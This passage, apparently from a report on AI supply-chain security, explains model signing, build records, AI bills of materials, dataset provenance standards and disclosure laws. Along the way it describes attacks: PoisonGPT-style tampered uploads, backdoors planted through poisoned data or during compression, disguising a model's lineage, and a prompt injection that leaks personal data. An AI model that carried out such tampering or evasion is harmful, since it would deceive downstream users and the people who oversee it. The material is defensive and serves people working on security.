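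Releasing a model's weights adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable model. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, and this should weigh much more heavily if the model would give substantial new help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. A developer can keep such a model closed while testing it and publish the weights later. Open security tools carry much less of this risk, and companies can benefit from them without open weights. NOOA, for example, works with both closed and open models.

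## Model provenance: signatures, build records and bills of materials

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people copy, compress and retrain them, so a company may download its copy from someone the developer has never heard of. Three kinds of record can help the company find out what it has. A signature identifies who vouched for the files and shows whether they have changed since. A build record describes how someone made the model, and a bill of materials lists what went into it. A user can check a signature independently, but the other two records still depend heavily on what the supplier chooses to write down.

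### Signing and checking one model

Suppose a developer called Northfield releases a model as four files: its settings, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes) and two files of weights. The software company from the earlier example wants to build its file-clearing agent on this model.

Northfield first runs each file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash.

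Northfield lists the file names and hashes in a manifest and signs it with its private key, a number that only Northfield holds. The signature is another string, computed from the manifest and the key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this exact manifest was signed with Northfield's private key, but they cannot use the public key to produce new signatures. Northfield uploads the signed manifest alongside the model.

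The software company downloads everything, checks the signature and computes the hashes of the files on its own disk. It then compares these hashes with those in the manifest. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash the company computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 7d1e09 | 7d1e09 | Match |
| Tokenizer | c250fa | c250fa | Match |
| Weights, part 1 | 91b7e3 | 91b7e3 | Match |
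| Weights, part 2 | a41f6c | 03c9d8 | No match |

The last file has changed, so the company should reject the model. The company cannot tell from the hashes whether an attacker altered the file or the download was faulty.

An attacker who controls the download site could put the new hash in the manifest, but Northfield's signature would then no longer match. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature would be valid, so the company is safe only if it requires Northfield's key and got that key from somewhere the attacker does not control.

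Google (2023) gives PoisonGPT as an example of an attack that signatures make detectable. In that demonstration, researchers edited an open model to give a false answer and uploaded it under the original developer's name with one letter missing. According to Google, a tampered model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to whoever signed it. Tracing the signer helps after an attack, but a user who overlooks a missing letter in the developer's name may also overlook it in the signer's.

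### The OpenSSF format

In June 2025, OpenSSF turned this procedure into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, one signature covers all of a model's files and can also cover datasets. The signature is in a separate file, so developers do not have to change or repackage the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the three layers of this file:

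- an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software, which lists each file with its hash
- an envelope that keeps the statement and its signature together
- a Sigstore bundle, which adds the material needed to check the signature, such as a certificate.

Developers can sign models with their existing keys or certificates, but a thief who copies a long-lived key can use it to sign malicious models. With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the signer instead proves their identity through an existing account, receives a certificate that soon expires, and signs the model. A public log records each signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still check the signature after the certificate expires because proof of the log entry accompanies the model. Someone who takes over the account could still sign models as its owner, though the owner might notice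 the log entry.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (November 2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI's supply chain workstream, recommends OMS and explains how it works with very large models. A computer can hash many files at once, or hash a huge file in pieces. Users can check the files they load without checking the rest. A hash of the whole list of file hashes, called a root hash, gives other records a single short identifier for the model.

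CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. CoSAI also recommends that users check the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory, because the first check would miss a later change on a company's own servers.

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write OMS, says Google's Kaggle platform is also adopting it. But Hugging Face alone had nearly three million public models in 2026, so one signed catalogue is only a start. The signing software was also immature, since Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was still labelled "Alpha".

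Users also have to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies running Nvidia's signed models still have to arrange the check themselves. Red Hat distributes a tool that verifies a model before an application starts, but only if someone has labelled the application for checking. It would be safer to refuse unsigned models by default and require staff to approve exceptions.

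### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed the manifest, and matching hashes show that the files are the ones the manifest lists. Neither proves that the model is safe, that the training data were lawful or that the signer was honest.

Northfield's signature would still be valid if an attacker had poisoned the training data to put a backdoor in the model, or if Northfield had trained on pirated books. Northfield could also sign a false statement about its test results. Under the approach CoSAI recommends, users decide which signers to trust and stop trusting any who make false claims. This gives developers a reason to be honest, but users can respond to a false claim only after someone discovers it.

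A signature also does not show that a model is current. An attacker could offer the software company an old version with a known flaw, and Northfield's original signature would still be valid. The software company therefore has to check the version too.

Customers of closed models usually cannot use these signatures, because they receive answers rather than model files. They have to trust the provider about which model produced an answer.

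CoSAI accepts that signing a model does not guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. But it wrongly claims that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature can help a developer prove that someone else altered a model, but if the files are unchanged, a plaintiff could use the signature as evidence that the developer released the faulty model.

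### CoSAI's levels of maturity

A signature can cover more than file hashes. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity ("this model has this hash"), provenance ("we made it from these inputs by this process") and other properties, such as a test score. Its three maturity levels add these claims in stages.

| Level | What the signed records contain | What the software company could do |
|---|---|---|
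| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's hashes and the signer's identity | Notice that the weights have changed |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links to the models and other components used | Find every model it made from a base model that Northfield has withdrawn |
| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy | Details of data, training and tests that software can read | Automatically refuse a model unless its record names an approved dataset |

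The levels are a sensible order to start in, but CoSAI gives general descriptions rather than tests for reaching each one, so two companies could claim level 3 with very different records. A company also cannot trace a model's origins at level 2 if its supplier only signs hashes. At level 3, software can confirm that Northfield signed a statement about its dataset, but not that the statement is true.

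### What SLSA needs for a training run

CoSAI's contributors are extending the SLSA framework to models. SLSA was designed for ordinary software, where a build turns source code into a finished program. A SLSA record identifies the service that ran the build, the build instructions, the source code and other inputs, and the hash of the result. SLSA's first build level requires only that this record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. The third adds protections so that the person who started the build cannot forge it.

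The last of these protections matters most if an intruder compromises a developer's account. An intruder who could start a build but not alter its record would leave evidence of the code used in the build.

For a training run, the record would also need:

- hashes of the datasets, and of any base model
- the filtering and ordering of the data
- the training code and settings, including random seeds
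- the hardware and software used
- the intermediate versions of the model, and any changes people made during the run.

The last item has no close equivalent in most software builds, which often take minutes. Training a large model can take months, and engineers may stop it, remove bad data and restart from an earlier version. A record of only the original settings and final weights would omit these changes.

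Outsiders can often check an ordinary software build by repeating it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when rebuilt. Repeating a large training run could cost many millions of dollars, and small differences in the order of calculations can change the weights. Users therefore have to rely more on the record of the training run. If a frontier developer trains on its own computers, it is also the company protecting the record that others are supposed to use to hold it to account.

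Protected hardware may offer a partial solution. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes a system called AICert that uses such hardware to bind a model to its training settings and dataset hashes. This could prove which data files went into a training run, but not where the developer got them or whether it was allowed to use them.

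### Bills of materials in SPDX and CycloneDX

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. If researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, a company with complete lists could search them for every affected model. The two most common formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both originally covered ordinary software and have since added fields for AI.

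| Information | SPDX | CycloneDX | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An AI package with a name and version | A component of type "machine-learning-model" | Repository; mostly automatic |
| File hashes | Integrity fields | Hash fields | Computed automatically |
| Licence | Required for an AI package | Licence field | Supplier's declaration, copied automatically |
| Training settings | Hyperparameter entries | Model parameters in a model card | Configuration files or the supplier |
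| Datasets | Separate dataset records | Components of type "data" | Supplier |
| Test results | Metric entries | Results in a model card | Supplier, unless someone repeats the test |
| Limitations | A limitation field | Considerations in a model card | Supplier |
| Energy use | Quantity and unit | Energy entries in a model card | Measurements or the supplier |

A model card is the developer's description of a model, its intended uses and its limitations. CycloneDX puts much of its AI information in a structured version of this card, while SPDX attaches that information to the AI package. For someone looking for a poisoned dataset, this difference matters less than whether the supplier listed the dataset.

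Neither format ensures complete documentation. SPDX's AI profile requires a licence entry for every AI package, but *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows that fields such as limitations and energy consumption may be empty. A file can therefore meet the standard and contain almost nothing about training. Filled-in fields may also be hard to check. For example, SPDX AI publishes a sample record with a test score of 0.4669192, which a reader could not reproduce without the test data and method.

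In *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), Friedman and Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examine which fields suppliers could realistically complete. They recommend starting with names, versions, suppliers, licences and ways to check integrity. A dataset's original sources, processing history and country of origin are much harder to record, and many major developers also treat their training data as a trade secret. They also recommend marking missing information as a "known unknown", so that customers can tell an unanswered question from one that nobody asked.

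### Government guidance

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published joint guidance on 12 May 2026 that lists 50 elements in seven groups, covering the record itself, the AI system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). Under the guidance, a model's entry should include a hash and the method used to compute it, and a dataset's entry should describe how the data was collected, processed and labelled.

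The agencies call these "minimum elements" but say they are not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson reasonably object that an optional list cannot serve as a minimum. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to complete consistently. Another weakness is that the list puts a model's lineage inside a general description. Software that has to trace thousands of models needs a separate field for each parent model's hash.

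The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. The EU's AI Act requires documentation of training data and methods for high-risk systems, but not as an AI bill of materials.

Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments and customers could begin with a simpler contractual requirement. A supplier would have to know which models, datasets and software its product contains, and be able to answer questions about them. Payment card companies already impose a similar rule on software. The requirement would help customers find out whether a product they use contains a particular dataset, even before the industry agrees on a format.

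### How complete the records are

Erfan and colleagues tested how much of a CycloneDX record a program could fill in from public information. They used a tool from OWASP to generate records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool scores each record out of 100 based on which fields are present.

The average was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. Even these scores are generous, because every record received 20 points for the basic structure that the tool itself creates. Coverage varied greatly between fields:

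| Field | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Source code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |

Nearly all the records had a description, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text. A customer who only checks that the fields are filled in could accept a record that is almost useless. The study also did not check whether the information present was true.

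The tool probably accounts for some of the gaps. Fields for intended use, ethical considerations and information about training were missing from the records of all of the nearly 98,000 models, although many model cards discuss these subjects. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods may affect which fields appear. The dataset figure is more informative because it varies with the model's documentation. Among models linked to a research paper, 64.93% listed a dataset, compared with 35.35% of the others.

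### Signed originals and compressed copies

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits, instead of the files the developer signed. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 or 5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Someone other than the developer often makes the copy, and the copy's hashes do not match the developer's manifest.

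The publisher of a compressed model can sign it, but the signature does not prove that it came from the original. A dishonest publisher could add a backdoor during compression and still sign the result. The strongest check is to compress the original again in the same way and compare the hashes of the two compressed copies.

Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders had enough information to reproduce published model files. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two had no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to reproduce its file exactly. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the computer environment that produced the file, but the model cards did not supply the missing details either.

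The problem seems fixable. For four repositories, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files tested. Liu and Tsai then supplied a missing setting that affects how the computer rounds numbers and, for some models, the exact compression used for each part. With these details, they reproduced seven of eight files on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on ARM processors. One rounding setting gave identical files on all the platforms they tested and increased the model's prediction error by only 0.06%. Publishers could use this setting and record the other inputs with little extra work.

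Reproducing a compressed model exactly does not show that it is safe. An attacker can prepare full-size weights that behave normally but become harmful after compression. An honest publisher who compressed those weights would produce the harmful file, and anyone who repeated the compression would get the same file. Users therefore have to test the compressed model as well as the original.

### Fine-tuned and merged models

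Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights. If the software company fine-tunes Northfield's model on examples of file management, Northfield's signature no longer covers the weights, so the company has to sign the new version. To preserve the chain of provenance, the company should record the root hash of Northfield's model, a hash of the new training data and the settings it used.

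If the company publishes its model with only a new signature and the name "FileHelper", the next user can check that the files came from the company but cannot trace them to Northfield. If Northfield later announces that its model has a backdoor, that user may not know the warning applies to FileHelper.

Merging makes a model's history harder to follow because it combines the weights of several models, often without further training. If a merge takes a simple average of two models, a weight of 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3. Many other pairs also average to 0.3, so a reader cannot work out the calculation from the merged file alone. The record should therefore include the hash of every parent and the proportions used. The parents may also have incompatible licences, or share an ancestor that is missing from their documentation.

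Friedman and Leiserson accept that lineage is difficult to document precisely after merging or extensive retraining. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes another difficulty, which arises when several organisations change a model in turn and each needs to vouch for its own part. The paper also reports that current methods lack an efficient way to bind evidence about training data to the models derived from that data.

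Model platforms could prevent many breaks in provenance records by asking for the hashes of the parent models at upload and showing a warning if they are missing. An uploader could still lie, but most missing records are probably left out because they are inconvenient to provide rather than to deceive anyone.

### Inferring a model's ancestry

When records are missing, investigators can look for evidence of a model's origin in the model itself. If they have the weights of two models, they can compare them layer by layer. Models trained from separate random starting points normally have very different weights, while light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values, so a strong match is good evidence of a shared origin. But someone can rearrange a model's internal units without changing its answers, which easily defeats a test that only compares weights in the same positions.

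Investigators who don't have the weights, as with closed models, can give both models the same prompts and compare their answers. If the models agree much more often than unrelated models do, including on unusual mistakes, they may be related. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of weights, because two models may also give similar answers if they learned from the same public text, or if one learned from the other's output without using its weights. Neither test necessarily shows which model came first.

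Error rates matter especially in large searches. Suppose a test detects 95% of a model's descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If Northfield ran it on 10,000 models, 50 of them descendants, it would find about 48 of the descendants but also flag about 100 unrelated models, so roughly two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. The same test would be much more useful for checking one model that Northfield already had good reason to suspect. Anyone publishing a test's accuracy therefore needs to give both error rates and describe the models tested, including any that someone had tried to disguise.

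Liu and Tsai measured the limits of a related test, which checks whether a compressed file could have been made from its stated original without tampering. In their trials, the test could miss tampering spread evenly over up to about 0.2% of the weights (16 million in a model with eight billion) because the changes resembled ordinary rounding differences. It also missed a targeted change to the part of the model that represents words. They therefore recommend reproducing the file exactly, which is possible only if the publisher kept the necessary records.

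## Data provenance

A signed model's full bill of materials may still list a dataset only as "web text, 2024". To learn who wrote the text and whether the developer had any right to use it, a customer needs a record of the dataset itself. Companies that buy and sell data have drafted a common form for such records, and the EU and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data. The voluntary form covers far more detail than either law requires, but it suits data that somebody sells, and developers take much of their training text from the open web.

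### What a dataset record has to cover

Suppose the software company wants to fine-tune Northfield's model on examples of office workers asking for files to be archived or deleted, and a data broker offers it a suitable dataset. Before paying, the company would want to know:

- the source, meaning who first produced the data and who is now supplying it
- how, where and when someone collected it
- the licence
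- what the people who appear in the data consented to
- what changes anyone has made since, such as removing names or duplicates
- which uses the supplier permits.

W3C's *PROV-DM*, a general model for describing the history of information, defines provenance as covering the source of data, its collection and any changes to it. Licence and consent need separate entries, because two companies can hold identical copies of a dataset when only one has the right to train on it.

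Data provenance, which concerns what a model was trained on, is different from content provenance, which concerns where an output such as a picture or video came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for signed credentials that are attached to a file and list the tool that created it and later edits, but a screenshot doesn't preserve them. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a faint pattern in the content itself, so it can survive some copying and editing, but a detector finds only the watermarks it was built to detect. A newspaper could use either method to establish that an image came from a particular generator, but not to learn which photographs the generator was trained on.

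### The Data Provenance Standards

The Data & Trust Alliance proposed eight standards in November 2023. Nicastro's *AI Transparency* (2023) lists them as lineage, source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, and intended use and restrictions. Nineteen companies worked on them, including IBM, Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart. Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024), an interview with the Alliance's director, reports that the group held more than 150 sessions and tested the draft with over 50 organisations. Version 1.0.0, from July 2024, has only three standards (Source, Provenance and Use), each with a set of fields.

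The table shows a completed record for the broker's dataset. Both the broker (Larkfield Data) and the hosting company that produced the data are invented. The fields are slightly simplified from the descriptions in Lisa Bobbitt's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* and the CDP Institute's *Why data provenance standards are essential for modern marketing success* (2024).

| Standard | Field | Entry |
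|---|---|---|
| Source | Version of the standards | 1.0.0 |
| Source | Dataset title | Tidewater File Requests |
| Source | Unique identifier of the record | LF-2291-03 |
| Source | Location of the record | A page on Larkfield's website |
| Source | Issuer, who answers for the dataset | Larkfield Data, with a contact address |
| Provenance | Original source, if different | Tidewater Hosting |
| Provenance | Lineage: records of any parent datasets | None available |
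| Provenance | Place of collection | Ireland and Germany |
| Provenance | Dates of the data | January 2023 to June 2025 |
| Provenance | Issue date | 1 September 2025 |
| Provenance | Method | Export of customers' support requests; duplicates removed |
| Provenance | Format | Text in CSV files |
| Use | Confidentiality | Contains personal information |
| Use | Consent: the wording people saw | "We use your requests to improve our storage service" |
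| Use | Privacy tools applied | NameMask 2.1, which replaces names with codes |
| Use | Permitted places for storage and processing | European Union |
| Use | Licence | Commercial; allows model training |
| Use | Copyright, patents and trademarks | Some requests quote customers' documents |
| Use | Intended use | Training software that answers support requests |

The company can spot several problems before it spends anything. Larkfield's licence allows model training, but Tidewater's customers agreed only to the use of their data to improve a storage service, so Larkfield may be selling a right it never had. The company cannot process the data on American servers. Larkfield also intended the dataset for software that answers requests, which is much less dangerous than deleting files.

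The separate entries for issuer and source matter because third parties can republish data as if it were their own, and aggregators often leave out how they compiled it, as Montgomery (2024) explains in *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency*. Without the Tidewater entry, the company would probably have asked Larkfield about consent and accepted the answer.

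Some fields ask for evidence where the draft asked for a judgement. IBM had its own researchers and developers fill in records for several kinds of dataset, then had its ethics experts check the answers. According to IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024), people who struggled generally did so because the guidance was unclear, not because they lacked expertise. One difficult question was whether the data was anonymised, since the correct answer depends on legal definitions. IBM recommended asking for the name of the privacy tool instead. If Larkfield names NameMask, a buyer can look up what the tool does, but a "yes" would be hard to interpret. Garrepy's *Data & Trust Alliance Releases v1.0.0 of Data Provenance Standards* reports that the final version made the questions about privacy tools and consent wording more specific.

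Even with a perfect record, the company would still need to make its own checks. If most of the deletion requests happened to concern folders with "2019" in their names, the agent might learn to treat every such folder as old. The company could discover this only by examining the data. The record is also the supplier's own account, and even a signed record would not show that Tidewater's customers saw the consent notice.

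### IBM's results and the move to OASIS

The main evidence that the standards save time comes from IBM, which helped write them. Over eight months, the average time IBM took to clear a dataset for use fell by 58% for third-party data and 62% for its own. Montgomery says that IBM introduced other technology and process changes in the same period, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the standards. OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter* repeats both figures as results of testing the standards but doesn't mention the other changes. A fairer test would have compared clearance times for similar datasets with and without the new records.

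OASIS set up its committee in 2025 to turn version 1.0.0 into a formal technical standard. The proposers included people from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Red Hat and the American National Security Agency. The charter extends the scope from whole datasets to individual tables and columns. This would help with the Tidewater data, where the column of customers' messages is far more sensitive than the column of dates. The charter excludes labels for misinformation, leaving users to judge whether the data is true.

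The committee hoped to finish by late 2025 but was still revising its schema that December. *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (Bobbitt, 2026) asked the committee's eight voting members to approve a first draft, and six did. All six work for Cisco, IBM or Blue Street Data, which is a narrow base for a cross-industry standard. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the draft, dated 7 May, to public comment until 12 June.

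Competing formats include SPDX's dataset records and Croissant, a machine-readable format that some data portals can generate automatically. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, has also extended the dataset cards on Hugging Face. Its *Dataset Specification* requires anyone who makes a new dataset from older ones to write a new card that refers to all of them. Following this rule would have filled the empty lineage field in Larkfield's record if Tidewater had already written a card.

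The AI Alliance requires contributors to confirm that they own the data or have the owner's permission to license it. It limits the crawled datasets it accepts because web pages often have mixed origins and licences. The same problem makes the Data Provenance Standards hard to apply to crawled data. Larkfield can name one source and one licence, but a crawl of a billion pages may have millions of owners, most of whom never licensed their work or heard from the company that copied it.

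### What the audits found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, showed how unreliable dataset records were before these efforts began. In its first large audit, published in 2023, the group traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared the original licences with those listed on popular hosting sites. The audit found that the sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had an error rate above 50%. A developer who relied on a site's label could easily have broken the creator's terms without knowing it.

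A second audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), examined the rules that some 14,000 websites set for crawlers. Within about a year, site owners had closed off more than 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. A licence field alone cannot account for these changes in permission, because one developer could have copied a page before the owner objected and another could have copied the same page afterwards. The record also has to include the date of collection and the site's rules on that date.

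The group's third audit covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in the widely used ones came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. In such cases, a label could accurately copy the licence the dataset's creator wrote and still mislead, because the creator had granted rights that the original source withheld, as Larkfield may have done.

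These audits are old, and hosting sites may have improved since. A 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues followed licences further, from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face to 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms by choosing a more permissive licence. Most of the model records that Erfan and colleagues generated named no dataset. These studies measure different things, so their figures do not form a trend, but none of them gives a buyer reason to rely on the labels.

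### The EU summary and California's AB 2013

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Providers use it to give the rough size of their training data, name the large public datasets they used, and describe their licensed, scraped, user-generated and synthetic data. For scraped data, they also name their crawlers and the websites they drew on most.

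California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The law lists twelve subjects for the summary, including the data's sources or owners, the number and types of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and how the developer cleaned it.

| | Data Provenance Standards | EU summary | AB 2013 |
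|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Data suppliers, voluntarily | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI offered to the public in California |
| Subject | One dataset | All of a model's training data | The datasets behind a system or service |
| Detail | About 20 fields, including consent and place of collection | Large public datasets and top websites by name; the rest in general terms | General statements on twelve subjects |
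| Audience | Buyers and their lawyers | The public, especially rights holders | The public |
| Exemptions and limits | No duty to take part | Shorter website list for small companies; until August 2027 for models released before August 2025 | Systems only for security and integrity, for operating aircraft, or for national security and available only to federal bodies; systems released before 2022 |

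The EU's list of websites is the most specific disclosure either law requires. A provider must name the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies may stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large provider that scraped two million domains would name 200,000. The list would probably include a national newspaper but not an illustrator's small website, and neither the newspaper nor the illustrator would learn which of their works the provider had copied.

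California does not require a list of websites. A developer might satisfy several of the twelve points with one sentence saying its data includes copyrighted material from the public internet. But AB 2013 covers more companies, because it also applies to those that substantially modify someone else's system, including by fine-tuning. If the software company offered its retrained agent to the public in California, it could have to describe the Tidewater data. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would generally become a provider in the EU only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used for the original model, which is very unlikely.

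As a buyer, the software company would need to know who licensed the training data to Northfield and what consent the people in that data had given. Under either law, it could learn that Northfield trained on licensed data without learning either of these things.

### What developers have published

Some developers have gone well beyond the legal minimum. The Swiss universities behind Apertus, an open model released in September 2025, published an EU summary and the means to reconstruct the training data. They also removed a website's pages from that data if its owner had objected to AI crawlers, including pages from crawls that predated the objection.

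Large commercial developers have mostly published only the categories of data they train on. OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements under AB 2013 describe broad groups, such as public web pages, material from commercial partners and data from users, without listing individual datasets. This may well be enough for a law that asks for a high-level summary, but it is of little use to a researcher checking whether a test question was in the training data, or to an author looking for a particular book.

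The best-known independent review is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. In its December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier, partly because some questions had become harder and new companies had been added. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, while IBM scored 95. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to companies that ask for such records and does not compete at the frontier.

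The index measures disclosure, not accuracy. Outsiders such as researchers and customers can see that a developer has published a summary, but they usually cannot check it against the data. The EU's AI Office can use its enforcement powers to do so.

### The dispute over detail

Rights holders want to know which works a developer used so that they can ask for payment, refuse permission or sue. When the Commission published its template, a coalition of European authors, musicians, publishers and other rights holders complained that it would not let them do so. Researchers need detail to study bias, find test questions that leaked into training, and trace a poisoned source to the models trained on it.

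Developers reply that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and compel it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case went on. The trade-secret argument has some force for the proportions in which a developer mixes its sources and for the filters it applies, since both can take expensive experiments to find. It is much weaker for the names of websites that every competitor also crawls.

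Cost is a stronger objection to requiring a complete inventory than to requiring a summary. Nobody could identify the owner of every page in a large crawl, and a law that required it would favour the few companies that could afford to try. But the crawler already records each address and the time of the visit, so keeping and searching that log should be fairly cheap.

Developers' strongest reason to object to publishing provenance records is legal exposure. In 2025, a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use under American copyright law, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the case. The distinction depended on how the company had obtained the books, which is information a provenance record contains. Publishing such a record could help a developer defend itself if its sources were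 lawful, but would provide evidence against it if it had used pirated books. This risk explains why companies are vague about their sources, but it is a poor reason for a legislature to permit vague disclosure.

There is also a security argument for withholding some details. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues studied large public image datasets that were distributed as lists of web addresses. They showed that, for $60, they could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two such datasets. Anyone who downloaded the images afterwards would have received whatever the new owners put there. Publishing hashes of the original files lets users detect such a swap, but if a developer publishes the exact addresses it plans to crawl again, an attacker could still see where to plant material.

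Most of these concerns are about publishing the full record, which rights holders do not need. A developer could instead let them submit a web address or book title and tell them whether it appears in the training data, with an independent auditor checking a sample of the answers. The illustrator would then get an answer that the EU's list cannot provide, without the developer having to reveal its data mixture or filters. The service would also have to search for copies, because other websites may have republished the illustrator's drawings.

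## Governance: responsibilities, controls and audits

Governance work gives each safeguard an owner and has someone else check it. Without a clear owner for each safeguard, a company can have signed models, detailed dataset records and a good sandbox, and its agent may still delete a customer's live files because nobody was responsible for setting the agent's permissions. Industry and standards bodies have published several frameworks for assigning and checking these responsibilities within a company and between suppliers. Since September 2026, the largest American developers have promised to let outsiders check their controls, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to arrange these checks.

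### One control from risk to audit

Most of these frameworks follow roughly the same five steps. The table applies them to the software company's file-clearing agent.

| Step | What the company does | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| List the risk | Records that the agent could delete live customer files | Staff list attacks but forget mistakes |
| Choose a control | Lets the agent's account delete files only in the archive folder | Staff write "delete only old files" in the prompt and set no technical limit |
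| Name an owner | Makes the head of the agent team accountable for the limit | The company names a department, and nobody in it acts |
| Collect evidence | Keeps the permission settings, regular access reviews and a log of blocked deletions | The records prove only that a policy exists |
| Have it checked | Asks someone outside the team to try to delete a dummy file from the live folder, using the agent's account | The team tests its own work |

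The last test takes a few minutes. If the dummy file disappears, the control has failed, however good the paperwork is.

The owner has to repeat the review because permissions change. For example, an engineer may open the live folder to the agent for one urgent job and forget to close it. The owner also needs enough authority to refuse a colleague, such as the sales director, who wants the limit lifted. Otherwise, the owner is accountable for a limit they cannot enforce.

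### CoSAI's division of duties

CoSAI reports that the Risk Map group in its risk governance workstream has developed a framework for identifying, analysing and mitigating security risks in AI systems. Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies supply parts of one system. After a failure, according to CoSAI (2026), the model provider usually blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model's limitations.

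CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May, is meant to settle this in advance. It divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Each activity should have exactly one accountable party, who answers for the result. A responsible party does the work. The table shows some of the assignments.

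| Activity | Model provider | Cloud host | Application developer | User organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Not involved | Support | Responsible | Accountable |
| Identity and access management | Not involved | Responsible | Support | Accountable |
| Data connections and plugins | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Application safety systems | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
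| Model safety and security | Accountable | Support | Support | Not involved |
| Fine-tuning | Accountable | Support | Responsible | Support |
| Computing infrastructure | Support | Accountable | Support | Not involved |

CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for how susceptible the model is to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud host is accountable for isolating its customers from one another. The application developer is accountable for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for deciding what it could access.

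The division of responsibility also depends on how a company obtains its AI. A business that subscribes to ChatGPT mainly has to govern how its staff use the service and what data they enter. A business that runs a downloaded model on rented machines takes on almost all the responsibilities, including most of the work of keeping the model safe. The software company runs its model this way, so it could not expect Northfield, the model's developer, to be responsible for much.

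### Disputes over the division

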